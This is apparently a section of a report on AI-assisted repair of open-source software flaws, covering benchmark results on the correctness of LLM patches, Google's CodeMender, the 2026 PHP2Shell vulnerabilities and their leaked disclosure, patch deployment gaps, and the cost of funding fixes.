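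A correct patch would compare the caption's length with the space available. The program must still display ordinary captions, and other programs that use the same copying code must be able to keep calling it in the same way. Maintainers also have to work with the patched code afterwards. A single check inside the copying code protects features that someone adds later, whereas a check pasted into each existing feature will probably be left out of a new one.

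### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The usual test of an AI patch is to rerun the known exploit and then the project's existing tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) shows how a bad patch can pass both. For example, `range`, a function that builds lists in the programming language PHP, crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. One plausible patch raises an error unless both inputs are text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a mix of number and text that PHP deliberately allows.

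To measure how often this happens, Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, along with the tests that developers added when they fixed each bug. These tests check whether the repaired code does what the developers intended, and the models never saw them.

| Model | Stopped the known exploit | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
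| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' new tests, even though nearly every patch passed the existing ones. The measure in the last column may be somewhat too strict, because a developer's test can reject a sound patch that makes a different design choice, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

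Extra help can also improve the less useful measure, the share of exploits stopped, much more than it improves the patches. On the 62 bugs in the Go language, showing Sonnet 4.0 the exploit's source code raised the share of exploits it stopped from 69% to 95%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. A company that counts stopped exploits can therefore report a big improvement when its patches are only slightly better.

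Manual review also shows that a patch can prevent a crash without fixing the bug. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual check of 31 crash-preventing Linux kernel patches written by GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers judged 10 plausibly correct and 14 wrong. The other 7 changed the right functions but didn't properly address the cause of the crash.

### Success rates since 2025

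Google's early work using AI to patch crashes found by fuzzing reached a fix rate of 15%, according to Meta (2025). Later studies report much higher rates, but they differ in how much help the models got and what counted as a fix.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) gave 14 models one attempt at patching each flaw and showed them only the faulty function. Of the 15 real Java flaws, 8 were patched by at least one model. The models did worse on 41 artificial flaws, which earlier researchers had made by altering repaired code until the original exploit test failed again. Only 10 of these were patched by any model. The models may have remembered some of the real fixes from training. Both counts are generous because a patch only had to compile and pass the exploit test.

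*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) also required patches to pass the project's full test suite. A small Gemini model wrote 319 patches for 64 Java flaws, and 24.8% were fully correct. Another 10.3% passed the functional tests but left the flaw exploitable, so an ordinary automated release process would have let them through. The model fixed infinite loops in 45% of attempts, but none of its 40 patches for missing input checks worked. Writing such a check requires knowing which inputs the application should accept, and the code alone may not make that clear.

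Models repair more flaws when given past fixes and analysis tools. *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that traces how data moves through the faulty code, then looks up flaws with similar causes in a collection of 5,480 past flaws and their patches. It tests its own patch and can revise it up to five times. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it repaired 46 of 55 C and C++ flaws, at about $0.30 and 50 seconds each, while five models working alone repaired between 24 and 30. That comparison overstates the benefit of the past fixes, because the models working alone could not test and revise their patches. PatchAgent, an existing agent that does test its patches, repaired 39 with the same Gemini model. A repair again counted as successful if it stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests, so some of the 46 might not satisfy a maintainer.

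*PatchBench* (2026) is stricter. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects, and it moves flaws into new code and alters the surrounding program so that models can't rely on remembered fixes. It also checks whether each patch removes the flaw or only blocks one input. Wheeler reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), that the best agent solved 59% of the tasks and that 67 were not solved by any agent.

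A disputed study by the password-manager company 1Password found a much lower rate than *PatchBench* did. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recent flaws, including one in Linux and one in Chrome. They chose flaws whose official fixes had touched several files, functions or code paths. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for 6,080 patches:

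- 26.0% fixed the flaw without harming anything else.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both.

When the models received only correct information about the flaw and its fix, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%.

Critics object to both the prompts and the grading. A review by Trail of Bits, which Wheeler summarizes, found that some prompts recommended the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that 86% of the 3,067 patches it counted blocked the supplied exploit. The review also says that blocking an exploit is not a full repair, so the 86% doesn't refute the 26%. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post, points out that the grading system missed most of the defects it was built to catch. That is a serious weakness, but correcting it would lower the rate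 of clean fixes. Trail of Bits also has an interest in the argument. It was OpenAI's partner in a patching program and had previously employed all the study's authors, as Hussain notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026).

The 26% is best read as a result for hard flaws under unhelpful conditions. For more typical flaws, roughly 60% is a better estimate of what the best models could do by mid-2026. The improvement from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 suggests that newer models do better still.

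### CodeMender and patches in real projects

Patches from Google's CodeMender agent have to pass tests and be accepted by maintainers. Within six months, open-source projects had accepted its first 72 fixes, some in programs as large as 4.5 million lines, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The agent tries to find the root cause of a flaw, then tests its patch with fuzzing and by comparing the program's behavior before and after the change. A second model then reviews the patch. Human researchers also reviewed every patch during the pilot, according to Particle News. The 72 fixes show that a carefully supervised agent can produce patches that maintainers accept, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because the count excludes patches that Google discarded or maintainers refused.

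In July 2026, Google began offering its CodeMender agent to businesses as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. A week later, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google had connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender tries to attach a patch to the report. Google checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests, and during the beta its engineers also review each patch. This is a fairly clear case of dedicated funding, since Google pays for the fuzzing, the model and the reviewers on behalf of projects it doesn't own.

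Problems can appear after a maintainer has accepted a change. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed accepted changes of all kinds, not only security patches, that AI coding agents had made to software projects. About 4% needed a confirmed follow-up fix in the weeks after acceptance, and the odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. These figures exclude flaws that nobody has noticed yet.

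### Skill, time and permission

Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. By November, Anthropic knew of only 629 patches for the open-source flaws its models had found. Model skill probably does not explain the difference, because the companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, while Anthropic had searched the open-source projects with the stronger Mythos Preview.

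Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. A company's developers can accept a change to their own code and undo it if it causes trouble. An outsider who has written the same patch can only propose it, usually in private, and wait for a volunteer to decide.

The companies also pay people to do this work. Firefox is open source, yet Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to OpenSSF (2026). Its employees have the time to review patches and the authority to accept them. Publishing the source code therefore does not explain slow repairs. The company figures are also incomplete. We cannot tell from the 2,100 figure how many flaws the scans found, how serious they were or how many of the patches were correct.

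Better models would save maintainers some repair time, but the big saving would come only when maintainers trust the patches enough to stop reading most of them. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 patches that all stop their exploits, and each takes half an hour to review. If a third are wrong, as with Opus 4.7, the maintainer spends 50 hours reviewing and then has to fix about 33 flaws some other way. If a better model gets only five wrong, far less repair work remains, but the review still takes 50 hours because the maintainer can't tell in advance which five are bad. Wheeler quotes the 1Password researchers' argument that judging a complex patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one.

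Maintainers also reject AI patches for reasons that have little to do with the flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that these reasons include code style, failing tests and too little test coverage. A better model can probably fix most of these problems, but it can't get patches into projects that refuse all AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram say that Google sends such projects no patches.

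If reviewing is the main constraint, money for people should help more than money for models. OpenAI and Trail of Bits are trying this in their Patch the Planet program, which pairs dozens of paid security engineers with maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its first week the program found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports across 19 projects. These figures don't show how many proposals maintainers accepted. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot is better evidence because it counts completed fixes. Maintainers fixed 55 of 99 flaws after experts had checked the reports and worked out fixes.

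### Updating components

Some flaws can't be fully fixed in a project's own code. Apache Batik, a library for vector images, had a flaw that let a malicious image file read private files on the same machine. A full repair needed a safer setting in the code and an upgrade to a newer version of Batik. None of the 14 models that Garg and Degiovanni tested made both changes. This was partly because of the test's design, since the models were given a single function and the version number was in another file. An agent with access to the whole project could at least find the version number.

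The upgrade may then break something else. Most programs rely on many outside components, called dependencies, and a new version of one can behave differently from the old. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Of these, 83% were concerned about the extra work from frequent component updates, and only 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by a lack of time (22%). The head of ActiveState, which helped sponsor the survey, wrote the article, but the answers are plausible.

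General models can help update dependencies, but they also add to the number that need updating. An agent can change a version number, run the tests and repair code that no longer works. But 60% of those surveyed said that AI coding tools had increased the number of dependencies in their software. If a project has poor tests, neither an agent nor a person can be confident that an update is safe.

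### Rewriting unsafe code

Patching memory-safety flaws one by one leaves a program in a language that allows them. Rust and Go prevent most such mistakes automatically, so rewriting an old C program in one of them could remove thousands of possible flaws, including ones nobody has found. A rewrite would not remove every flaw. Le and colleagues' collection includes 25 bugs from Rust projects, some of them memory-safety flaws.

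Keeping the old language and adding protection takes less work. CodeMender did this in parts of libwebp, an image library, by adding annotations that specify how much memory each piece of data may use. The compiler then inserts checks that stop the program before it accesses memory outside those limits. Google DeepMind says the annotations would have blocked a 2023 exploit of the library.

General agents have clearly made it cheaper to write the new code for a full rewrite. It is much less certain that they have made rewriting cheap overall, and none of the patching studies above tests this. A rewrite should be easier to check than a patch in one respect, because the old program still runs and an agent can feed millions of inputs to both versions and investigate every difference. A patch for a single flaw has no such reference, because it has to change the old program's behavior.

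But matching outputs won't show whether people can maintain the new code. If a library has 100,000 lines and a careful reviewer reads 200 an hour (both invented figures), reviewing the rewrite takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, even if the code costs nothing. Maintainers who know only C would have to learn another language, and the rewrite would still have to work with every program that depends on the library. For now, the best candidates are probably small components that read untrusted files, such as image decoders. Memory flaws are most dangerous there, and a reviewer can still read all of the new code.

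## Releasing and installing fixes

A patch protects nobody until the project releases it and the people who run the software install it. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, which security companies named PHP2Shell, made both steps urgent for much of the web. PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that it runs on about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, including Wikipedia and WordPress blogs.

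### Two flaws in the core of PHP

PHP limits how much memory each web request may use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was preparing some internal data, PHP could leave that data unfinished and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that this flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. On servers running PHP inside Apache, a common web server program, the attack worked with default settings and before any of the website's own code ran.

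The other flaw was that, after a fatal error, PHP could keep pointing to memory from an earlier request. A later request could then use that memory even though PHP had freed it. A researcher used this flaw to run code through a real web application.

Nearly every request passes through the code that contained these flaws. That made them dangerous and also hard to fix, because changing that code could slow PHP down or break its many third-party extensions.

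### Two years from warning to fix

The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned a security audit of PHP in 2024, the first by outsiders in years. Over two months, the security company Quarkslab found 27 issues, 17 of them security-related, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. While fixing one of the issues Quarkslab found, a developer contracted by the Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw.

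PHP's security team suspected that attackers might be able to use the flaw, but nobody found a way. The team developed several competing fixes, each with a serious drawback: some would have broken existing programs or given attackers new ways to crash a server, and others needed changes to so many extensions that coordinating them seemed impossible. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. The few developers who understood this part of PHP well enough also had a lot of other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024, but the Foundation describes a team that tried to act and could not choose among the options.

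The Foundation blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. More money would have paid for more of the developers' time, but the team would still have had to decide which drawback to accept. The team has since begun moving toward majority decisions.

PHP received more help in 2026. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a six-month, full-time security position, paid for by a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. Alpha-Omega and the Foundation also worked together to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. On July 30, the security company Calif began another audit as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported that the memory-limit problem let attackers run code on servers. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI also reported the same underlying problem on August 11, and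 the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24.

Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reports that, according to Wiz's researchers, exploiting the flaws took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". The team already knew about the memory-limit flaw, so AI mainly proved that attackers could use it. Because of that proof, everyone working on security at the Foundation put the fix first from August 11, and they eventually worked weekends and around the clock.

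They still needed 71 days. The 30-day limit that Anthropic is introducing in January would have expired on September 10, with no patch ready and most of the web exposed.

### The leak and the emergency release

The companies involved planned to keep the flaws secret until patches were available, and they succeeded until two days before the planned release. Then rumors appeared on social media, and on October 20 the flaws' identification numbers began circulating. Greig reports two further mistakes. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after the company deleted it. Early on October 21, the software company Chainguard published packages containing the fix, which it had received in advance so its users could update promptly. This let attackers compare the old and new versions while everyone else waited for the official patch. The Foundation accused Chainguard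 of breaking the agreement, and Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

PHP moved its release forward by a day and published the patches at 13:40 UTC on October 21. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches were released. The attempt also came before the identification numbers leaked, so somebody outside the group may have found the flaw separately or heard about it privately. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

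Website operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (CERT-EU, 2026), an advisory from the European Union's own computer security team, recommended that organizations unable to patch immediately consider disconnecting internet-facing applications from public networks. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took sites offline and that the Internet Archive was temporarily unavailable.

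Even site owners who promptly installed the October PHP patches had to update again within a month. Two days after those patches were released, another serious PHP flaw became public, and it was still unpatched on the morning of November 19 (Arghire (2026), *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). By later that day, PHP had patched seven critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October (Arghire (2026), *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

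The damage was much smaller than people had feared. Operators of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, tried to exploit the flaws, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in by October 23, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026). The security analyst Sanabria wrote the following week that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work, because the flaws were so hard to exploit. One startup owner claimed that hackers had stolen the company's source code. Attackers eventually exploited the flaws, but not on a mass scale, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

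### What the PHP case means for the two views

The discovery supports the byproduct view. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, and within 12 days it had helped professional researchers prove something that PHP's experts had only suspected. OpenAI's program set up that audit and gave PHP access to security models that most people cannot use (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*). But OpenAI acknowledges that Wiz found both flaws independently, and Wiz's report arrived only 13 days after Calif's. Without Patch the Planet, the PHP team would probably still have learned of the danger within weeks.

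The repair gives more support to the dedicated-investment view. The Foundation argues that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the fix full time. It was seeking sponsors, so it had a reason to emphasize this, but the two years of stalled work make its claim believable. PHP's security team has also worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July. AI helps sort them, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

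Companies also protected many websites out of self-interest. Cloudflare, for example, wrote firewall rules for sites that use its network. The largest gap was among servers whose owners had stopped maintaining them, and neither general models nor the money spent on PHP had done much to protect those.

### Servers that no patch will reach

Software projects support each version for a limited time, after which the version is "end-of-life" and the project stops fixing its flaws. The October patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, even though PHP 8.1 and older versions had the same flaws.

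Greig reports that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, reported an end-of-life version, and only 85,000 were running the newest releases available before the emergency. Among addresses whose version VirusTotal could determine, end-of-life versions outnumbered fully updated ones by about nine to one. These figures measure how slowly people install routine updates.

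The true share of end-of-life servers is probably well above 15%, because many servers hide their version. Cisco Talos initially estimated in *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026) that about 50% of PHP systems will not receive a patch. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, puts the share at about three in four among services that disclose a version. That figure may be too high for PHP as a whole, because careful administrators are more likely to hide the version.

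Some of these servers may be safer than they look, because Linux distributors such as Ubuntu sometimes copy security fixes into old versions that the original project no longer supports. A patched server can still report the old version number. One internet address can also host hundreds of websites, so the number of addresses is not the number of websites. VirusTotal's figures measure how much PHP is visible on the internet, not how many systems an attacker could take over.

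Even so, the estimates show how much deployment can matter. In the formula find × check × fix × deploy, the first three terms were close to 1 for the original PHP flaws by the evening of October 21. The share of systems protected could then be no higher than the share that could get the patch. If Cisco Talos's estimate is right, that was about half, and a better bug-finder could not have raised it.

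Moving off an old version of PHP is harder than installing a patch, because code written for PHP 7 may not run on PHP 8. Users also have to move again when support for the new version ends. Cisco Talos urged users of older versions to upgrade to at least PHP 8.2, but the PHP project stops supporting 8.2 on December 31, 2026. Anyone who upgraded only to 8.2 in October will be without security fixes again after ten weeks.

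### Fixes that never reach a release

Sometimes users install every update and still don't get the fix. Developers usually repair a flaw first in a project's main branch, the copy of the code where they prepare future versions. They then have to copy the repair into the versions people are using, which is called backporting. If they forget, the released version stays vulnerable while the repair is visible in the project's public history.

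*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a researcher at the security company Orca who scans open-source projects for security fixes that were never backported. Nisimi's scans have returned thousands of matches, including serious flaws in popular projects. The worst flaws were easy to find because the developer's note on the fix often named the public security advisory it addressed. Orca sells security products, and some of the matches may be harmless, but attackers can run the same search and need only a few exploitable flaws.

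Nisimi says maintainers usually know they are fixing a vulnerability. Small teams tend to concentrate on new features, and only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so backporting remains mostly manual. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applies it. General models should be able to help a lot, since they can compare two branches and adapt a fix to older code. A maintainer would still have to list the supported versions and publish the release.

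### Equipment that is hard to update

PHP also runs inside devices that few people think of as web servers. Sanabria lists 12-year-old home routers, network storage devices and Cisco appliances, and expects to find PHP in almost any product with a web control page designed between 2000 and 2015. Owners cannot just install the new PHP, because the manufacturer has to build and test an update for each model and may have stopped making updates years ago.

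Hospitals, factories and water plants have additional problems installing fixes. A hospital usually needs the manufacturer's approval before changing the software on a scanner or infusion pump, and staff can't use the device during the update. A water plant or factory may only be able to stop its control computers during planned maintenance, perhaps once or twice a year. Waiting is often reasonable because a failed update can hurt patients or halt production. The OpenSSF survey found that fear of failed updates also delays fixes to ordinary software.

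The usual protection is to keep such equipment off the internet. Sanabria considers these devices low risk as long as they aren't exposed to untrusted networks, and recommended updating public websites first, which was sensible advice in October. But an attacker who gets in through a website or an employee's laptop may be able to reach the devices inside, much as the strongest models moved through AISI's simulated networks. Older equipment behind a firewall is therefore less safe than it was when such an attack required a skilled person's time.

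### Why a patch can raise the risk

A patch can reveal a flaw to attackers who hadn't found it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the developers fixed. Defenders then have to update every machine, since attackers who work out an exploit once can use it on any that remain unpatched.

General models such as Mythos Preview have made that work much faster, and in the Firefox tests an open-weight model could start it before users had received the fix. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can even build exploits from public clues about a flaw, which makes secrecy before a release less effective (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)).

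The PHP flaws were a partial exception, since the public exploits still did not seem to work in the week after the patches. That delay gave defenders time, but they could not have counted on it, because within two days of the release researchers at VulnCheck had got past one of the main protections, which hides where a program keeps its data in memory.

A simple model shows how the two speeds interact. Suppose that a million machines have a flaw, that half of the remaining unpatched machines get the patch every *h* days, and that attackers have a working exploit *a* days after its release. The number of unpatched machines after *t* days is 1,000,000 × 2^(−t/h). Adding these up from day *a* onward gives the total exposure in machine-days, where one machine-day is one vulnerable machine for one day:

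exposure = 1,000,000 × (h ÷ 0.693) × 2^(−a/h)

The table gives the exposure over the first 90 days for some invented values.

| Exploit ready after | Half of the remaining machines patched every | Exposure in machine-days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | 3.6 million |
| 2 days | 10 days | 12.5 million |
| 2 days | 2 days | 1.4 million |
| 2 days | 10 days, but half of all machines never get a patch | 50 million |

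When attackers take 2 days instead of 20, exposure more than triples, even if defenders are as fast as before. Faster patching can more than offset this increase. But if half the machines never get a patch, they soon account for most of the exposure, however quickly the others are patched.

Finding flaws faster creates more of these periods of exposure. In October, Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws. Bundling many fixes into one update helps, but an organization that tests each update before installing it still has more to check. Until installation catches up, a large increase in discoveries can leave organizations that install updates slowly in more danger than before.

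Defenders still have reason to look for flaws, because attackers can't later discover one that has been repaired. The PHP flaws had been in every version since 5.4, released in 2012. Calif and OpenAI reported the memory-limit problem on the same day, and Wiz found both flaws independently, so attackers with similar models would probably have found them soon. In that situation, secrecy delays attackers only a little. The case for leaving a flaw alone is stronger when the flaw is hard to rediscover and most of the affected machines can't be updated.

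### Ways to close the gap

Firewall rules are the fastest protection. Cloudflare began blocking PHP attacks at 03:02 UTC on October 21, more than ten hours before the patches came out, and its customers did not have to update PHP to be protected. OpenAI reports that Cloudflare and other partners had helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. Without that work, a firewall company would have had to write its rules after seeing an attack or the patch.

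But a firewall rule blocks only requests that look like a known attack. Cisco Talos warned that no temporary measure fully protected a server. For example, removing PHP's memory limit blocked one route to the memory-limit flaw, but an attacker could still trigger the flaw if the server actually ran out of memory. Many servers and devices are also not behind a service like Cloudflare's. Firewall rules are therefore useful for a few days while administrators install patches, but they are a poor long-term defense for end-of-life software.

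Automatic updates, like Firefox's, fix the flaw itself. Updated PHP packages were available from Ubuntu on October 21, and servers set to install security updates automatically could install them. But automatic systems usually stay within one major version, so they would not move a website from PHP 7 to PHP 8. They can also spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Updating a small group of machines first reduces that danger, but it gives attackers more time to exploit the rest.

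AI agents could shorten the parts of the job that are still manual. The questions that PHP operators spent October 21 answering mostly required finding information, and a general model with access to an organization's servers could probably answer many of them in minutes. It could also rewrite old code for a newer version of PHP, test the result on a copy of the site and undo the change if something broke. This is plausible because general agents can repair code and run tests, but a record of agents keeping thousands of live servers up to date would be stronger evidence. An organization would also have to let the agent change its most important systems, which would give attackers a new target.

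Agents will help most where somebody is responsible for the server and wants it updated. A small business that paid for a website in 2015 and forgot about it will not set up an agent, however cheap agents become. For such sites, the hosting company may be the only organization able to act. It can see which PHP versions its customers use, test newer ones, warn the owners and, as a last resort, disconnect the site. If it does this for thousands of customers who each pay a few dollars a month, it has to cover the cost of every site that breaks.

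## Who pays for scanning and repairing open-source software

A hosting company can at least charge its customers for keeping their websites up to date. Most open-source projects have no customers, so the money to find and repair their flaws has to come from somewhere else. It has to cover computing time for the models, and then people's time to check the findings, repair the flaws and release the fixes. A simple formula for the total is:

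cost = (projects × price of a scan) + (serious flaws × hours per flaw × hourly wage)

### A rough bill for a thousand projects

Carlini and colleagues report the cost of two scans with Mythos Preview. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the $20,000 total is a fairer measure of what the flaw cost to find. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

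Scanning 1,000 projects would cost $20 million at OpenBSD's rate of $20,000 each, or $10 million at FFmpeg's rate of $10,000. Both totals are probably too high, because OpenBSD is an entire operating system, much larger than most projects, and FFmpeg is large too.

Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws from its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. If each needs 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, the labor costs $4,000 a flaw, or about $15.6 million in total. The table's split of the 40 hours is also an assumption, and the last column assumes that the cost of the same scan falls 13-fold within a year.

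| Cost | Assumption | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1,000 projects at $20,000 | $20.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Checking | 8 hours per serious flaw | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Writing and reviewing repairs | 24 hours per serious flaw | $9.4 million | $9.4 million |
| Releasing fixes | 8 hours per serious flaw | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Total | | $35.6 million | $17.1 million |

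The 40 hours per flaw is the least certain number. Experts in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot needed at most about seven hours to check a finding and work out a fix, while the PHP team needed 71 days for its memory-limit flaw. Anthropic reports an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but that is calendar time, and a maintainer may spend most of it on other work. At 10 hours per flaw, the labor would cost $3.9 million, and at 100 hours it would cost $39 million.

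The cost estimate also leaves out the work of checking findings that turn out to be minor or wrong. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by May, about 19,100 more than the projected number of serious ones. Spending four hours on each of the extra 19,100 would add $7.6 million. Because the estimate combines the price of one scan with the results of another, it can show roughly how the costs compare but shouldn't be used as a budget.

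Even so, the total is small by the standards of the software industry. The 156,000 hours of labor are about a year's work for 78 people, though finding that many who know the code would be harder than paying them.

### When scanning gets cheaper

The 13-fold fall comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by about that much each year. A fall of that size would raise labor's share of the total cost from 44% to 91%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of about 5 to 10 times a year. After one year at that rate, the scan would cost $2 million to $4 million, and labor would still make up 80% to 90% of the total cost.

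The cost of using AI falls much faster for some tasks than for others. *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also describes rapid but unequal falls between 2023 and 2025. Neither source's comparison is specifically about finding vulnerabilities. AISI's tests on simulated networks are more relevant. On the hardest network, the median cost of breaking in fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out a couple of months later. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to think security is an exception to the general fall in costs.

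In practice, though, the total cost may not fall. Defenders want the model that attackers are about to get, and last year's model is a poor substitute even at a thirteenth of the price. Defenders might keep spending $20 million and use it for more scanning or a stronger model. If they then found twice as many serious flaws, the labor cost would double to $31.2 million. Cheaper models would have raised the total cost, although the extra work would also protect more software.

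AI could also reduce the labor cost. Cutting the 40 hours to 10 would lower it by three quarters, but maintainers would first have to trust AI patches enough to review them quickly.

### Why the users don't pay

Companies that depend on an open-source library could easily afford these sums between them. They mostly don't pay, because anyone can use the repaired code without helping to pay for the repair (the free-rider problem). *O$$ Security*, a 2024 study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council think tank, points out that maintainers often have no contract with the people who depend on their work. Most open-source licenses also provide the software "as is", so users can't hold the maintainers responsible for its flaws.

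Suppose 10,000 companies use a library with a serious flaw, and a $4,000 repair would gain each of them $100 (all figures are invented). Together they would gain $1 million, but no single company has a reason to spend $4,000 to gain $100, so each does better by waiting for somebody else to pay.

A single large user can have enough at stake to fund a repair alone. If one of 10,000 companies stood to gain $50,000, it would pay for the whole repair and the other 9,999 would get it free. Anthropic, for example, has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. The free-rider problem is therefore worst for code that thousands of small organizations depend on and no large one cares much about.

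General models make it easier for a company, such as a bank, to scan the open-source libraries it uses and patch its own copies. This protects the company but leaves the public version vulnerable unless someone sends the fix back. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, has warned that without coordination these fixes will be scattered across different patches and private versions. A company can also report the flaw to the maintainer without supplying a fix, which costs the company very little but may leave a volunteer with $4,000 worth of work.

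Much of this work is currently unpaid. At $4,000 each, the 629 patches that Anthropic knew of by November would be worth about $2.5 million. That is a high estimate for the unpaid work, because many of the flaws were minor and employers pay some of the maintainers. But a company can increase its budget more easily than volunteers can find more time. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes a Politico article in which Robin Bender Ginn, whose foundation looks after JavaScript projects, said, "We're running on fumes."

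After the PHP outages, Quintin (2026) wrote *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, arguing that companies should contribute both money and people. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, told Politico he was "a bit pessimistic" about whether anyone would care enough to act.

### Credits, cash and pledges

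Companies have announced very large sums for software security since March 2026, but adding them up makes little sense because they combine credits with cash and include pledges that may not have been spent yet. Credits let an organization use a company's models, while cash can also pay maintainers.

| Program | Announced sum | What it consists of | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Model credits | Chosen partners and other participants |
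| Anthropic's donations | $4 million | Cash | Open-source security groups and the Apache Software Foundation |
| Grants through the Linux Foundation | $12.5 million | Cash grants, probably including $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations | Open-source maintainers |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidized access, alongside training and technical help | US essential services |
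| IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell | $5 billion | A company's investment in a product it sells | Paying business customers |
| Akrites, an industry coalition | No total given | Pledged engineers and money | Widely used open-source projects |
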